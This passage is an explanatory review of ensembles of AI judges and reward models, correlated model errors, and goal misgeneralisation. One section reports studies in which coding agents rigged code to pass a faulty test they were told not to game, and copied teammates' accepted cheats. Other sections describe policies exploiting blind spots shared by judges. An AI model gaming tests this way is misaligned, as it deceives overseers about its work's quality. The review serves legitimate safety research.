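The fusion method, combinatorial fusion analysis, treats each of the five sets of scores as a separate judge. Let s_A(d) be judge A's score for claim d, and let r_A(d) be the claim's rank, where 1 is best. The two basic rules are:

- score fusion: average s_A(d) over the judges and choose the highest result
- rank fusion: average r_A(d) over the judges and choose the lowest result

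Each rule also has a weighted version, which depends on how differently the judges spread their scores. Let f_A(i) be the score that judge A gives to the claim it ranks in place i. For n claims, the cognitive diversity of two judges is

CD(A, B) = √(Σ (f_A(i) − f_B(i))² / (n − 1))

where the sum runs over all n places. A judge's diversity strength, DS, is its average cognitive diversity with the other judges. Weighted score fusion multiplies each judge's scores by DS, while weighted rank fusion multiplies each judge's ranks by 1/DS. Both then divide by the sum of the weights.

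In this invented example, score fusion and rank fusion choose different claims:

| Claim | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | **1.33** |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | **0.90** | 1.67 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Judges A and B slightly prefer X, and judge C strongly prefers Y. Rank fusion ignores the strength of these preferences, so it chooses X by two to one, while score fusion takes strength into account and chooses Y. Judge C also has the most unusual spread of scores, with a diversity strength of 0.53, compared with 0.32 for A and 0.28 for B. Weighted score fusion therefore gives C 47% of the weight, but weighted rank fusion gives it only 22%. Compared with equal weights, this makes score fusion favor Y more clearly and rank fusion favor X more clearly.

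Cognitive diversity compares the scores two judges give to their first choices, second choices and so on, regardless of which claims they chose. It can therefore be zero even when the judges disagree about what is good. Suppose one judge scores claims X, Y and Z as 1, 0.5 and 0, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. They rank the claims in opposite orders, but their cognitive diversity is zero because both give 1 to their first choice, 0.5 to their second and 0 to their third. High cognitive diversity is likewise little evidence that two judges make different mistakes.

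Rank fusion limits the effect of a single extreme score. A follow-up paper, *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026), gives an example from figure skating. Two judges award a skater 10 and the third awards 7, while every other score in the competition is at least 9.2. The skater comes last of eight by total score but second by total rank. The paper presents the 7 as manipulation, and if it is, the ranks are the better guide. But if the third judge alone had noticed a serious fault, rank fusion would have largely hidden it. It could likewise hide a very low score on one moral value, which may be an important warning.

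### How much did fusion improve the answers?

Five judges can form 26 panels of two or more: 10 pairs, 10 groups of three, 5 groups of four and the full set. Wu and Bouneffouf's team applied all four rules to every panel and compared the resulting answers with the human-revised ones using ROUGE-L and BERTScore. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore compares the words' meanings as a language model represents them.

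The table includes two versions of a rival system from *Contextual Value Alignment*, in which a trained model writes a new answer from the five originals.

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest single model (care) | 0.0821 | 0.8533 |
| Best single model (loyalty) | 0.1376 | 0.8663 |
| All five answers merged directly | 0.1318 | 0.8654 |
| Contextual aggregation (CVA-GS) | 0.1120 | 0.8728 |
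| Contextual aggregation (CVA-GS-DYN) | 0.1450 | 0.8754 |
| Score fusion | 0.1594 | 0.8831 |
| Weighted score fusion | 0.1598 | 0.8832 |
| Rank fusion | 0.1691 | 0.8847 |
| Weighted rank fusion | 0.1692 | 0.8849 |

Rank fusion did slightly better than score fusion, and the weights made almost no difference. But the results for all four rules are probably too high. Wu and colleagues describe comparing the candidates from the 26 panels with the human-revised answer and keeping the best one. They then measured the final answer's overlap with that same human answer, which a system in ordinary use wouldn't have. Even with 26 randomly chosen claims, using the human answer to pick the best would give a better result than picking without it.

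The follow-up system judges pairs of claims instead of single claims and makes its final choice without the reference answer. It forms 104 fused judges from the five original ones (26 panels times four rules), keeps the five with the greatest diversity strength, and repeats this for up to six rounds. It then averages the ranks from the last five judges. This raised BERTScore to 0.9098, while a single round reached 0.9007.

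Part of this gain did not come from fusion. When Wu and colleagues selected a pair of claims at random, the answer still scored 0.8827, closing more than a third of the gap between the best single model and the full system. The human answers are usually short, so cutting five long answers down to two claims probably increases the overlap with them by itself. Using two pairs of claims instead of one lowered the full system's score to 0.8936.

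The researchers also tried the method on a task with right and wrong answers. Five ordinary text classifiers had to predict whether people would consider an action clearly wrong. The best single classifier was right 89.7% of the time. The best fused combination reached 93.3% in the first round, but repeating the fusion didn't improve on that, and the best result in the third and last round was 92.2%.

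None of this tests robustness. Wu and Bouneffouf's team used held-out questions from the same corpus, and the system faced little optimisation pressure. In their worked example, it chose among 91 pairs of claims, and no model had been trained to make those claims score well. They acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture value alignment and that human evaluation is essential. A robustness test could use moral questions unlike those in the corpus, or train a policy to write claims with high fused scores and then ask people whether the answers kept improving.

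### Weights that depend on the user or the situation

Unlike VAS-CFA, the method in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (Dognin, Rios and colleagues, 2024) adapts its answers to the user's values. Each user has a moral profile, a list of numbers for how strongly the user holds each value. An aggregator model takes the question, the profile and the answers of five moral models as input and writes a final answer. It is trained to reproduce human answers from the Moral Integrity Corpus.

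The trained aggregator generally had the highest ROUGE scores in the comparison. A Llama 2 model prompted to combine the five answers did worse than every other system, including the same Llama model without the five answers. Access to several moral viewpoints was therefore not enough to produce a good combined answer.

Dognin and colleagues trained the five moral models with reinforcement learning, using a classifier for each value as the reward. The loyalty model's average probability of giving a loyal answer rose from 74% to 98%, but the same classifier provided the reward and measured the result, so the model could have learned to exploit the classifier.

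The right weights may also depend on the situation. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many people may need. Szabo and Modgil argue that the robot should give less weight to utilitarian judgment, which depends on consequences, when evaluating the insulin option, because it can't reliably predict who will need the insulin.

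Giving the same moral theory different weights for different actions can reverse a judgment on which all the theories agree. Suppose a utilitarian theory scores saving the insulin at 10 and saving the patient at 8, while a rule-based theory scores them at 3 and 2. Both theories rank saving the insulin higher. But if the utilitarian theory has a weight of 10% for the insulin and 50% for the patient, with the rest going to the rule-based theory, the fused scores are 3.7 and 5, and the robot saves the patient.

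Szabo and Modgil compare this reversal to Simpson's paradox. A hospital can have better survival rates than its rival for both mild and severe cases, but a worse rate overall because a larger share of its cases are severe. They therefore don't think the reversal is necessarily a mistake. Still, the weights become a new point of failure, because a system that misjudges its own reliability could reject an option that every theory prefers.

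### Reproducing disagreement or removing error

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) builds ensembles that preserve disagreement among people. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of its reward models that prefer one answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A, reward models with 70% of the weight should prefer it. A single reward model can prefer only one of the answers, so its squared error on this pair is at least 0.3² = 0.09.

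A fairly small ensemble can closely match the preferences of a large population. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and give each reward model one annotator's preferences. If a share p of the population prefers A to B, the share of reward models that score A above B has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one ensemble must have an error no larger than the average for random ensembles, so 25 reward models can achieve an average squared error of 0.01 or less.

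This proves that a good ensemble exists, but finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). Halpern and colleagues therefore add reward models one at a time, training each to correct the remaining mismatch. They tested this method on four sets of preference data using reward models with 8 billion parameters. Ensembles of two to four models had lower calibration error than any single reward model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

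Calibration can conflict with robustness. Suppose again that 70% of annotators prefer A. If the question is a matter of taste, a system that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% represents them well. But suppose A is correct and the other 30% were fooled by B's confident tone. The calibrated system then gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, whereas a majority vote among five independent annotators would be wrong only about 16% of the time. We can't tell from the votes alone whether a disagreement reflects different values or mistakes. Halpern and colleagues state that they want to reproduce the split rather than remove noise from it.

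Their ensembles also aren't designed to withstand optimisation. Each policy trains against a single reward model, so it can exploit that model's flaws. The definition of calibration covers only answers the starting policy would typically write, and strong optimisation moves the policy away from those. The researchers checked that the reward models ranked 100 sampled answers differently, but not whether the top-ranked answers were good. They also prove a limit on how much calibration worsens when engineers remove reward models with extreme preferences, but this guarantee covers only the same typical answers.

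### Letting the models argue

Models can also respond to one another before a judge decides. *Ensemble Debates with Local Large Language Models for AI Alignment* (Sarabamoun, 2025) reports 150 debates on 15 questions, such as whether universal basic income is necessary to address unemployment caused by AI. One model argued for the proposition, another against it, and a third chose the winner after two rounds. The models had 3.8 to 32 billion parameters.

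Debates among different models scored 3.48 on average, compared with 3.13 for debates using a single model. The paper gives the scale as seven points in one place and ten in another. Argument quality improved the most in relative terms, but only from 1.21 to 1.63. Scores rose by 1.25 on truthfulness questions and fell slightly on privacy and AI development. The 15 questions covered ten categories, so these differences are based on very few questions.

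The evaluator was a DeepSeek-R1 model, and models from the same family took part in the debates, so it may have favoured familiar ways of reasoning. Wu and colleagues also had their five moral models read and revise each other's answers over two rounds. The resulting BERTScore was 0.8698, barely above the best single model's 0.8663.

Debate could still correct errors that averaging can't, because one model may point out a flaw that the others missed. But the judge must recognise that the objection is sound. Neither experiment tested whether the debaters would find a planted error, or included a model trained to win with a misleading argument.

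### What a fusion rule must give up

Rank fusion is a version of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. Ordinary reward models work similarly, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. With unlimited data and complete freedom to score each answer, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by how often people would prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. Even a single reward model therefore fuses many people's judgments, and it tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over ones that people either love or hate.

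Every method of combining rankings has a cost. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two judges and three options, no rule can meet all the following conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties.
- If every judge prefers X to Y, so does the result.
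- No single judge always gets their way.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the judges order those two.

Majority voting on each pair of options does not always produce a ranking. If three judges rank them ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Rank fusion does not meet the last condition. In the earlier example with claims X, Y and Z, it chose X. Now suppose the models also produce two paraphrases of Y, and every judge ranks them just below Y. Judge C then ranks X fourth instead of second. X's ranks total 6 and Y's total 5, so Y wins, although every judge still ranks X and Y in the same order. This could easily happen in a system like VAS-CFA. In the follow-up paper's recycling example, three of the 14 claims were different ways of saying that pollution would be worse without recycling.

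Giving less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates can reduce this problem, but Halpern and colleagues note that someone must then decide when two answers count as close. Maskin, in *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the last condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people hold their preferences.

Score fusion avoids Arrow's result by using more information than rankings contain. It works only if the scores are comparable, and Arrow doubted that it made sense to add up different people's utilities. A score of 0.8 for care may not matter as much as 0.8 for loyalty, even if one classifier produced both. If we multiplied the care scores by ten, care would decide almost every choice.

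An ensemble can also choose one policy at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. A key example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's choice. Drawing one policy at random from a calibrated ensemble works similarly. Random selection preserves minority views, but if an attacker can fool one of five equally weighted policies, the system will fail about a fifth of the time.

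Choosing among these rules is itself a moral judgment. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that combining people's views can't replace moral judgment and only moves it elsewhere, often where it is hard to see.

A learned reward model can also violate a condition that its voting rule would satisfy. If every annotator prefers A to B, the Borda count always ranks A above B, but Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank B above A. The same weights must fit all the comparisons, so the best overall fit may get the unanimous one wrong.

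## When do different models fail in the same way?

Averaging, voting and fusion work best when models make different mistakes. But models from different companies share many of their mistakes, and the overlap is larger among more capable models. Models that have access to one another's work may also copy bad behaviour that they rarely show alone.

### Two models, one wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It excludes agreement on correct answers because two accurate models agree whenever they are both right. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question,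 it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models make the same mistake, because test writers include wrong options that look right. Two students who had never met would often fall for the same one, so some of the overlap comes from the questions. Whatever the cause, a majority vote is wrong when most models choose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

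Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés. They simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random choices would have left out only 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but if one model underrates a good applicant, the next firm's model may do the same.

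*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of a program from one specification. Many of the versions had failures in common. Knight and Leveson found the same with human programmers in the 1980s, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

Some of the measured similarity between models comes from the task rather than from shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting 568 events. Error is defined as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two excellent forecasters both give a 70% chance to something that doesn't happen, both are off by 0.7, so part of the correlation comes from how error is defined. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes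 a similar objection to the claim that language models' open-ended writing is converging. It argues that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, and that the original measurements had no human baseline.

### Judges favour models like themselves

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity, CAPA, that corrects for accuracy:

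similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement on a question is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adding up the products. The results are then averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

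Suppose two models always answer with full confidence and are each right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so they would agree on 65.3%. Models that agree only this often have a similarity of 0. If the two models actually agree on 80%, they exceed chance by 14.7 percentage points out of a possible 34.7, so their similarity is about 0.42.

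Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the judged models, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right while the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

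A judge can show this favouritism without recognising that a model is related to it. Without an answer key, a judge can only check an answer against its own knowledge, so it tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that judges on Helm overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't recognise the right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Using a judge from a different company removes only part of this bias.

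Differences between models are also useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels written by weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong model gained more when its mistakes differed from the weaker model's. This held after they controlled for the gap in accuracy, though the correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was modest (−0.35).

### Do different brands make a panel independent?

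*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families as judges. The judges had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. All nine judges disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

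Judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different families, by 0.05 on average. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93, and having all nine reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Standard statistical methods for weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

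Ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent people on the same kinds of items. This comparison is somewhat biased in favor of people, because a human majority also defined the right answer. On ambiguous items, a model that disagrees with a narrow majority may not be wrong.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, judges from the same model family were more likely to make the same errors. The average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat each judge working alone. A panel can therefore be useful even when most of its members add little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accordingly recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting companies or families.

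### When every model is wrong

If every model gets a question wrong, voting cannot produce the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Any method that picks one of the models' answers could therefore score at most 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

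Researchers usually report the correlation between pairs of models, but Chen proves that it doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. The table shows why with a small example, listing which judges are wrong when two panels of three answer four questions.

| Question | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | none |
| 2 | A | A, B |
| 3 | B | A, C |
| 4 | C | B, C |

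In both panels, each judge is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the first panel has a question that every judge gets wrong, and the second has none. Majority voting gives three right answers in the first panel but only one in the second.

Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between all pairs of the 67 models. It predicted that they would all fail on 2.3% of problems, less than half the true rate. Chen's explanation is a common shock. On a share π of questions every model fails, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability a:

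chance that all m models fail = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

With π = 5% and a = 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of questions and five models on 5.03%. Adding models never brings the figure below 5%.

Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share, because when dozens of models guess among a few options, one of them will probably guess right. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. For each question, at least one model chose the right option, but when the models had to write their own answers, they all failed the same 10 questions. These counts are small, and a mistake in an answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

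Combining answers from three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. But when Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models of mixed quality, majority voting scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones.

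### Where the shared mistakes come from

Developers train language models on overlapping collections of public text, so a common misconception can reach all of them. Developers also use similar preference training and network designs. Kim and colleagues examined some of these factors in pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Coming from the same company was associated with a rate of identical mistakes 6.6 percentage points higher, and sharing a network design with a rate 7.6 points higher. All the measured factors together explained only about a third of the variation between pairs.

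Experiments suggest that reward models can share biases when they are built on the same pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested ten leading reward models, each built on Llama or Gemma, by having them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships. One developer had trained both kinds on the same preference data, but its Llama version still scored "Freedom" highest and its Gemma version "Love". The underlying language models already differed in the same way before reward-model training.

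The researchers then trained their own reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed with more data and was mostly gone after roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. Another team's pair of reward models, trained by a method that preserves more of the original language model, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

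Ensemble members built on different base models can offset one another's inherited biases, which isn't possible when they all inherit the same biases from one base model. But as training on preference data reduces the inherited differences, the members come to share any flaws in that data. If the people who compared answers favored long ones too much, using different base models won't correct that bias.

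Training on another model's outputs can pass on its mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the models. This match suggests a common origin, though the answers alone can't show what it was.

More capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Because they compared models only across developers, a company's training on its own models' outputs can't explain the trend, though training on a rival's outputs could. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain it. Using a different network design may not make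 mistakes much less similar. If the trend continues, AI judges will become less independent just as people find it harder to check the answers themselves.

### Why an optimiser finds the shared blind spot

In ordinary use, a shared blind spot does harm only when a question happens to expose it. Optimisation makes that far more likely. Suppose each of five judges overrates a different trick by 10 points, and all five overrate one common trick by 4. Each judge's separate trick raises the panel's average by 2 points and the common trick raises it by 4, so a search for high averages will settle on the common trick. Using the minimum score instead of the average removes the gain from tricks that fool only one judge, but the common trick still adds 4 points.

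Image recognition researchers encountered this problem earlier. An adversarial example is an image altered to make a classifier mislabel it, often so slightly that people don't notice. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), Szegedy and colleagues showed that an image made to fool one model can also fool another.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested whether images designed to fool one large classifier also fool others. Images designed to produce any wrong label often did, but images designed to produce a particular wrong label almost never produced that label on a second classifier. When the researchers optimised images against several classifiers at once, a large proportion produced the chosen label on classifiers outside that group. The method also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model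 the researchers couldn't inspect. A policy trained against several judges may therefore learn outputs that also fool a judge that wasn't used in training.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains why separately trained classifiers share weaknesses. Images contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small alteration can reverse. Since the patterns are in the data, classifiers with different designs and different training samples tend to learn the same ones. The researchers trained five kinds of network on images altered to fool another network, with each image labelled as the class that network was fooled into predicting. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the other network's adversarial examples. Reward models may share a weakness for answer length in a similar way.

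The parallel has limits. The survey also describes a large study in which adversarial examples designed to produce a particular label did not transfer between network designs. Attackers also often use a classifier's internal calculations to choose which pixels to change, while a policy usually receives only scores. Results from image classifiers don't show how quickly reinforcement learning will find a shared weakness, but the policy trained on school mathematics with four judges from different developers did find one.

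### When models can see one another

The models discussed so far worked separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could read their teammates' work, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

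When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheating marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. At that 7% rate, there is about a 69% chance that at least one agent in a team of 16 would cheat independently. A larger team can therefore be more dangerous if its members copy one another, because it is more likely to include an agent who cheats first.

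The word "accepted" had a large effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also included a note that an audit had overturned the approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected work still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take the record as permission and also learn a working method from it, which would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

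Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But no agents cheated when the same networks worked on a second problem, so cheating doesn't always spread.

Models behaved very differently after a single accepted cheat. The share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%, and the share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were programming problems that honest code could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. How often such cascades start in ordinary work is unknown.

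### Could a varied ecosystem correct its bad members?

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) is more hopeful about variety and proposes an ecosystem of competing AI systems with different goals and values, in which others counterbalance any system that starts to behave harmfully. The argument comes from *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), a preprint whose revised version appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026.

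Some researchers begin their case for variety among AI systems with Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no general method can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. They infer that nobody can guarantee the alignment of a sufficiently general AI system, so we should manage misalignment instead of trying to eliminate it. That inference is too strong, because Turing's proof rules out a method that works for every possible program, but engineers may still be able to prove useful things about a particular system they designed to be checkable. The case for variety doesn't need the proof, though, since alignment could be unreliable in practice even if it were possible in principle.

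If the agents are independent and have unrelated objectives, the chance that all of them become harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. For ten agents that each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, that chance is one in ten billion. But if there is also a 2% chance of a common cause that makes them all harmful, such as a flaw in shared training data, the chance can't fall below 2% however many agents there are. The measurements by Kim, Goel, Chen and their colleagues make full independence implausible, but they cover wrong answers rather than harmful goals, so we can't use them to estimate how likely such a common cause is.

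Ten independent agents have a 65% chance of including at least one harmful agent, and adding more agents raises that chance. Variety protects people only if the good agents can recognise the harmful one and stop it in time.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues gave language models different roles, such as putting human welfare or the environment first, and had them debate provocative questions while a person or a deliberately subversive model tried to change their positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push towards harmful positions, but King's College London reports that this rigidity also made them harder to correct. Open models changed their positions more easily and expressed a wider range of views. The researchers measured changes in the meaning, tone and complexity of comments. They did not test whether different models fail in the same way, or whether one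 agent could prevent another from doing harm. They also created much of the variety through prompts, and a model told to argue for the environment may have the same blind spots as a copy told to argue for people.

Vaid's agents copied cheats, but honest agents could also restrain them, though only by speaking up. Each of the 12 networks included 64 agents that always submitted honest code. Cheating still reached 30% when these agents stayed silent, but only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings worked much less well after the system had approved a cheat. In small teams, a warning held cheating to 20% when the first cheat had not been marked as accepted, but 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning when it had been.

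## Does training in more varied situations teach the intended goal?

If every model learns the same wrong goal from the training data, combining the models won't correct it, but changing the data might. More varied training helps a system learn the intended goal if some of the new situations separate that goal from the things that usually occur with it. If the goal and those things still always occur together, the added variety can make the system more skilful without making it any clearer which goal it has learned.

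### The agent that ran past the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points by reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent trained on computer-generated levels with widely varying layouts, but with the coin always at the far right. The agent learned to play these levels well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This was goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal.

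An agent that only runs to the right will still get many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The original researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and doing it in more levels improved it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere.

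Training required more variety in a maze task, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was initially always in the upper right corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. To test whether both components had learned the same stand-in for the coin, the researchers made the final wall passable. The estimates peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The component that estimated reward had apparently learned to value the wall, while the one that chose actions had learned to move right. Neither mistake could show up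 in training as long as the coin stayed beside the wall.

The varied layouts even helped make this failure possible. An agent that sees little variety tends to memorise a sequence of moves, so it gets stuck when the level changes. The CoinRun agent had seen enough layouts to reliably reach the wrong place even when the level changed.

### A hundred varied scenes and two useful ones

Suppose a delivery robot trains in 100 offices that differ in size, furniture and lighting. In all of them, the recipient sits by the window. We then add two offices where the recipient sits elsewhere and count the successful deliveries under two rules:

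| Training offices | "Go to the recipient" | "Go to the window" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 varied offices | 100 | 100 |
| The same 100 plus two others | 102 | 100 |

Both rules work equally well in the first 100 offices, and they would in a million more of the same kind. The two additional offices distinguish the rules only slightly, because going to the window still succeeds 98% of the time overall. If training stops once the robot is within 3% of a perfect score, the robot may learn either rule.

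The robot could also get a perfect score by learning to go to the window except in those two offices, without learning to look for the recipient. Learning the exceptions is harder when there are many different ones. In a training set of 100,000 CoinRun levels, 2% is 2,000 levels.

There may also be more than one stand-in. If every recipient wears a red badge, "go to the red badge" still works after two of them move away from the window. In another of the maze experiments, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so position couldn't serve as a stand-in, but colour and shape still went together. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

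### Searching for the levels that matter

Engineers may not know which proxy goal a system has learned, so they can't always design the training situations that would distinguish it from the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies training methods that search for such situations automatically. They use regret, the best possible score in a level minus the current policy's score.

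In the office example, a robot that always goes to the window has a regret of 0 in each of the first 100 offices and 1 in each of the other two, so its average regret is only about 0.02. But an adversary choosing the training offices to maximize regret would use only the last two, where going to the window always fails. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest regret under the worst such choice.

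The paper proves that the choice of training objective makes a difference. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels separates the intended goal from its stand-in, and training gets within ε of the best average score. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere can still meet that standard, because it loses at most α on average. Under minimax regret, an ideal policy that can see the whole level has zero regret in every level. If training gets within ε of that ideal, the policy's regret is at most ε in every level, and therefore at most ε on average over any later mixture of those levels.

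An adversary that selects training levels for low scores could keep choosing mazes that no policy can solve. A search for high regret passes over these mazes because even the best possible policy fails on them, so their regret is zero.

The researchers tested two practical versions of the idea. The first, robust prioritised level replay (PLR), keeps a store of difficult levels and alternates between two steps:

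1. It generates new levels, estimates the current policy's regret on them, and stores those with the highest regret.
2. It trains the policy on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates.

The second method, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the levels it has just used and stores the edited versions if their regret is high. This lets it produce many variations of a useful level once it has found one, whereas PLR finds useful levels only by chance.

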